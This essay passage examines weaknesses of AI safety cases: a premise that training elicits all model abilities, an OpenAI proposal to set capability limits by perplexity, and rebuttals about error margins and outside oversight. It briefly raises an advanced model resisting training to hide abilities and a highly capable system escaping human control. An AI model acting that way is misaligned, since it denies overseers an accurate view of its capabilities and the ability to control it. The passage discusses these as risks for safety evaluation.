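Safety cases have a different weakness, because an argument is only as strong as the science behind its premises. The fourth premise in the worked example was that training brings out any ability a model has. Clymer and his colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand well when this holds, and that an advanced model might resist the training. There are no reference tables for a language model's hidden abilities like the ones engineers use for the strength of steel.

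InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in late 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a limit. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

OpenAI favours setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and a safety case that treated them as equally capable would rest on a false premise. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal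 code.

Altman and Brockman also argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. If they are right, a developer could prove its model trustworthy without showing that people could remain in control of it.

Defenders of safety cases accept that the science is immature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls the methodology "still early-stage" and asks for more research before anyone settles on best practices. The defenders' best reply to critics is that a company that releases a model without a safety case relies on the same doubtful premises without writing them down. Stating the premises shows researchers what to investigate and critics what to challenge.

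Developers can also leave a margin for error. If the model in the example can't fill in a simple web form, it is far from being able to run a business, so a modest mistake about its abilities won't matter much. These margins shrink as models improve. Once they are gone, the defenders' reply works only if somebody can refuse permission because a premise is too weak. British nuclear inspectors have that power, but no outsider does under the White House accord.
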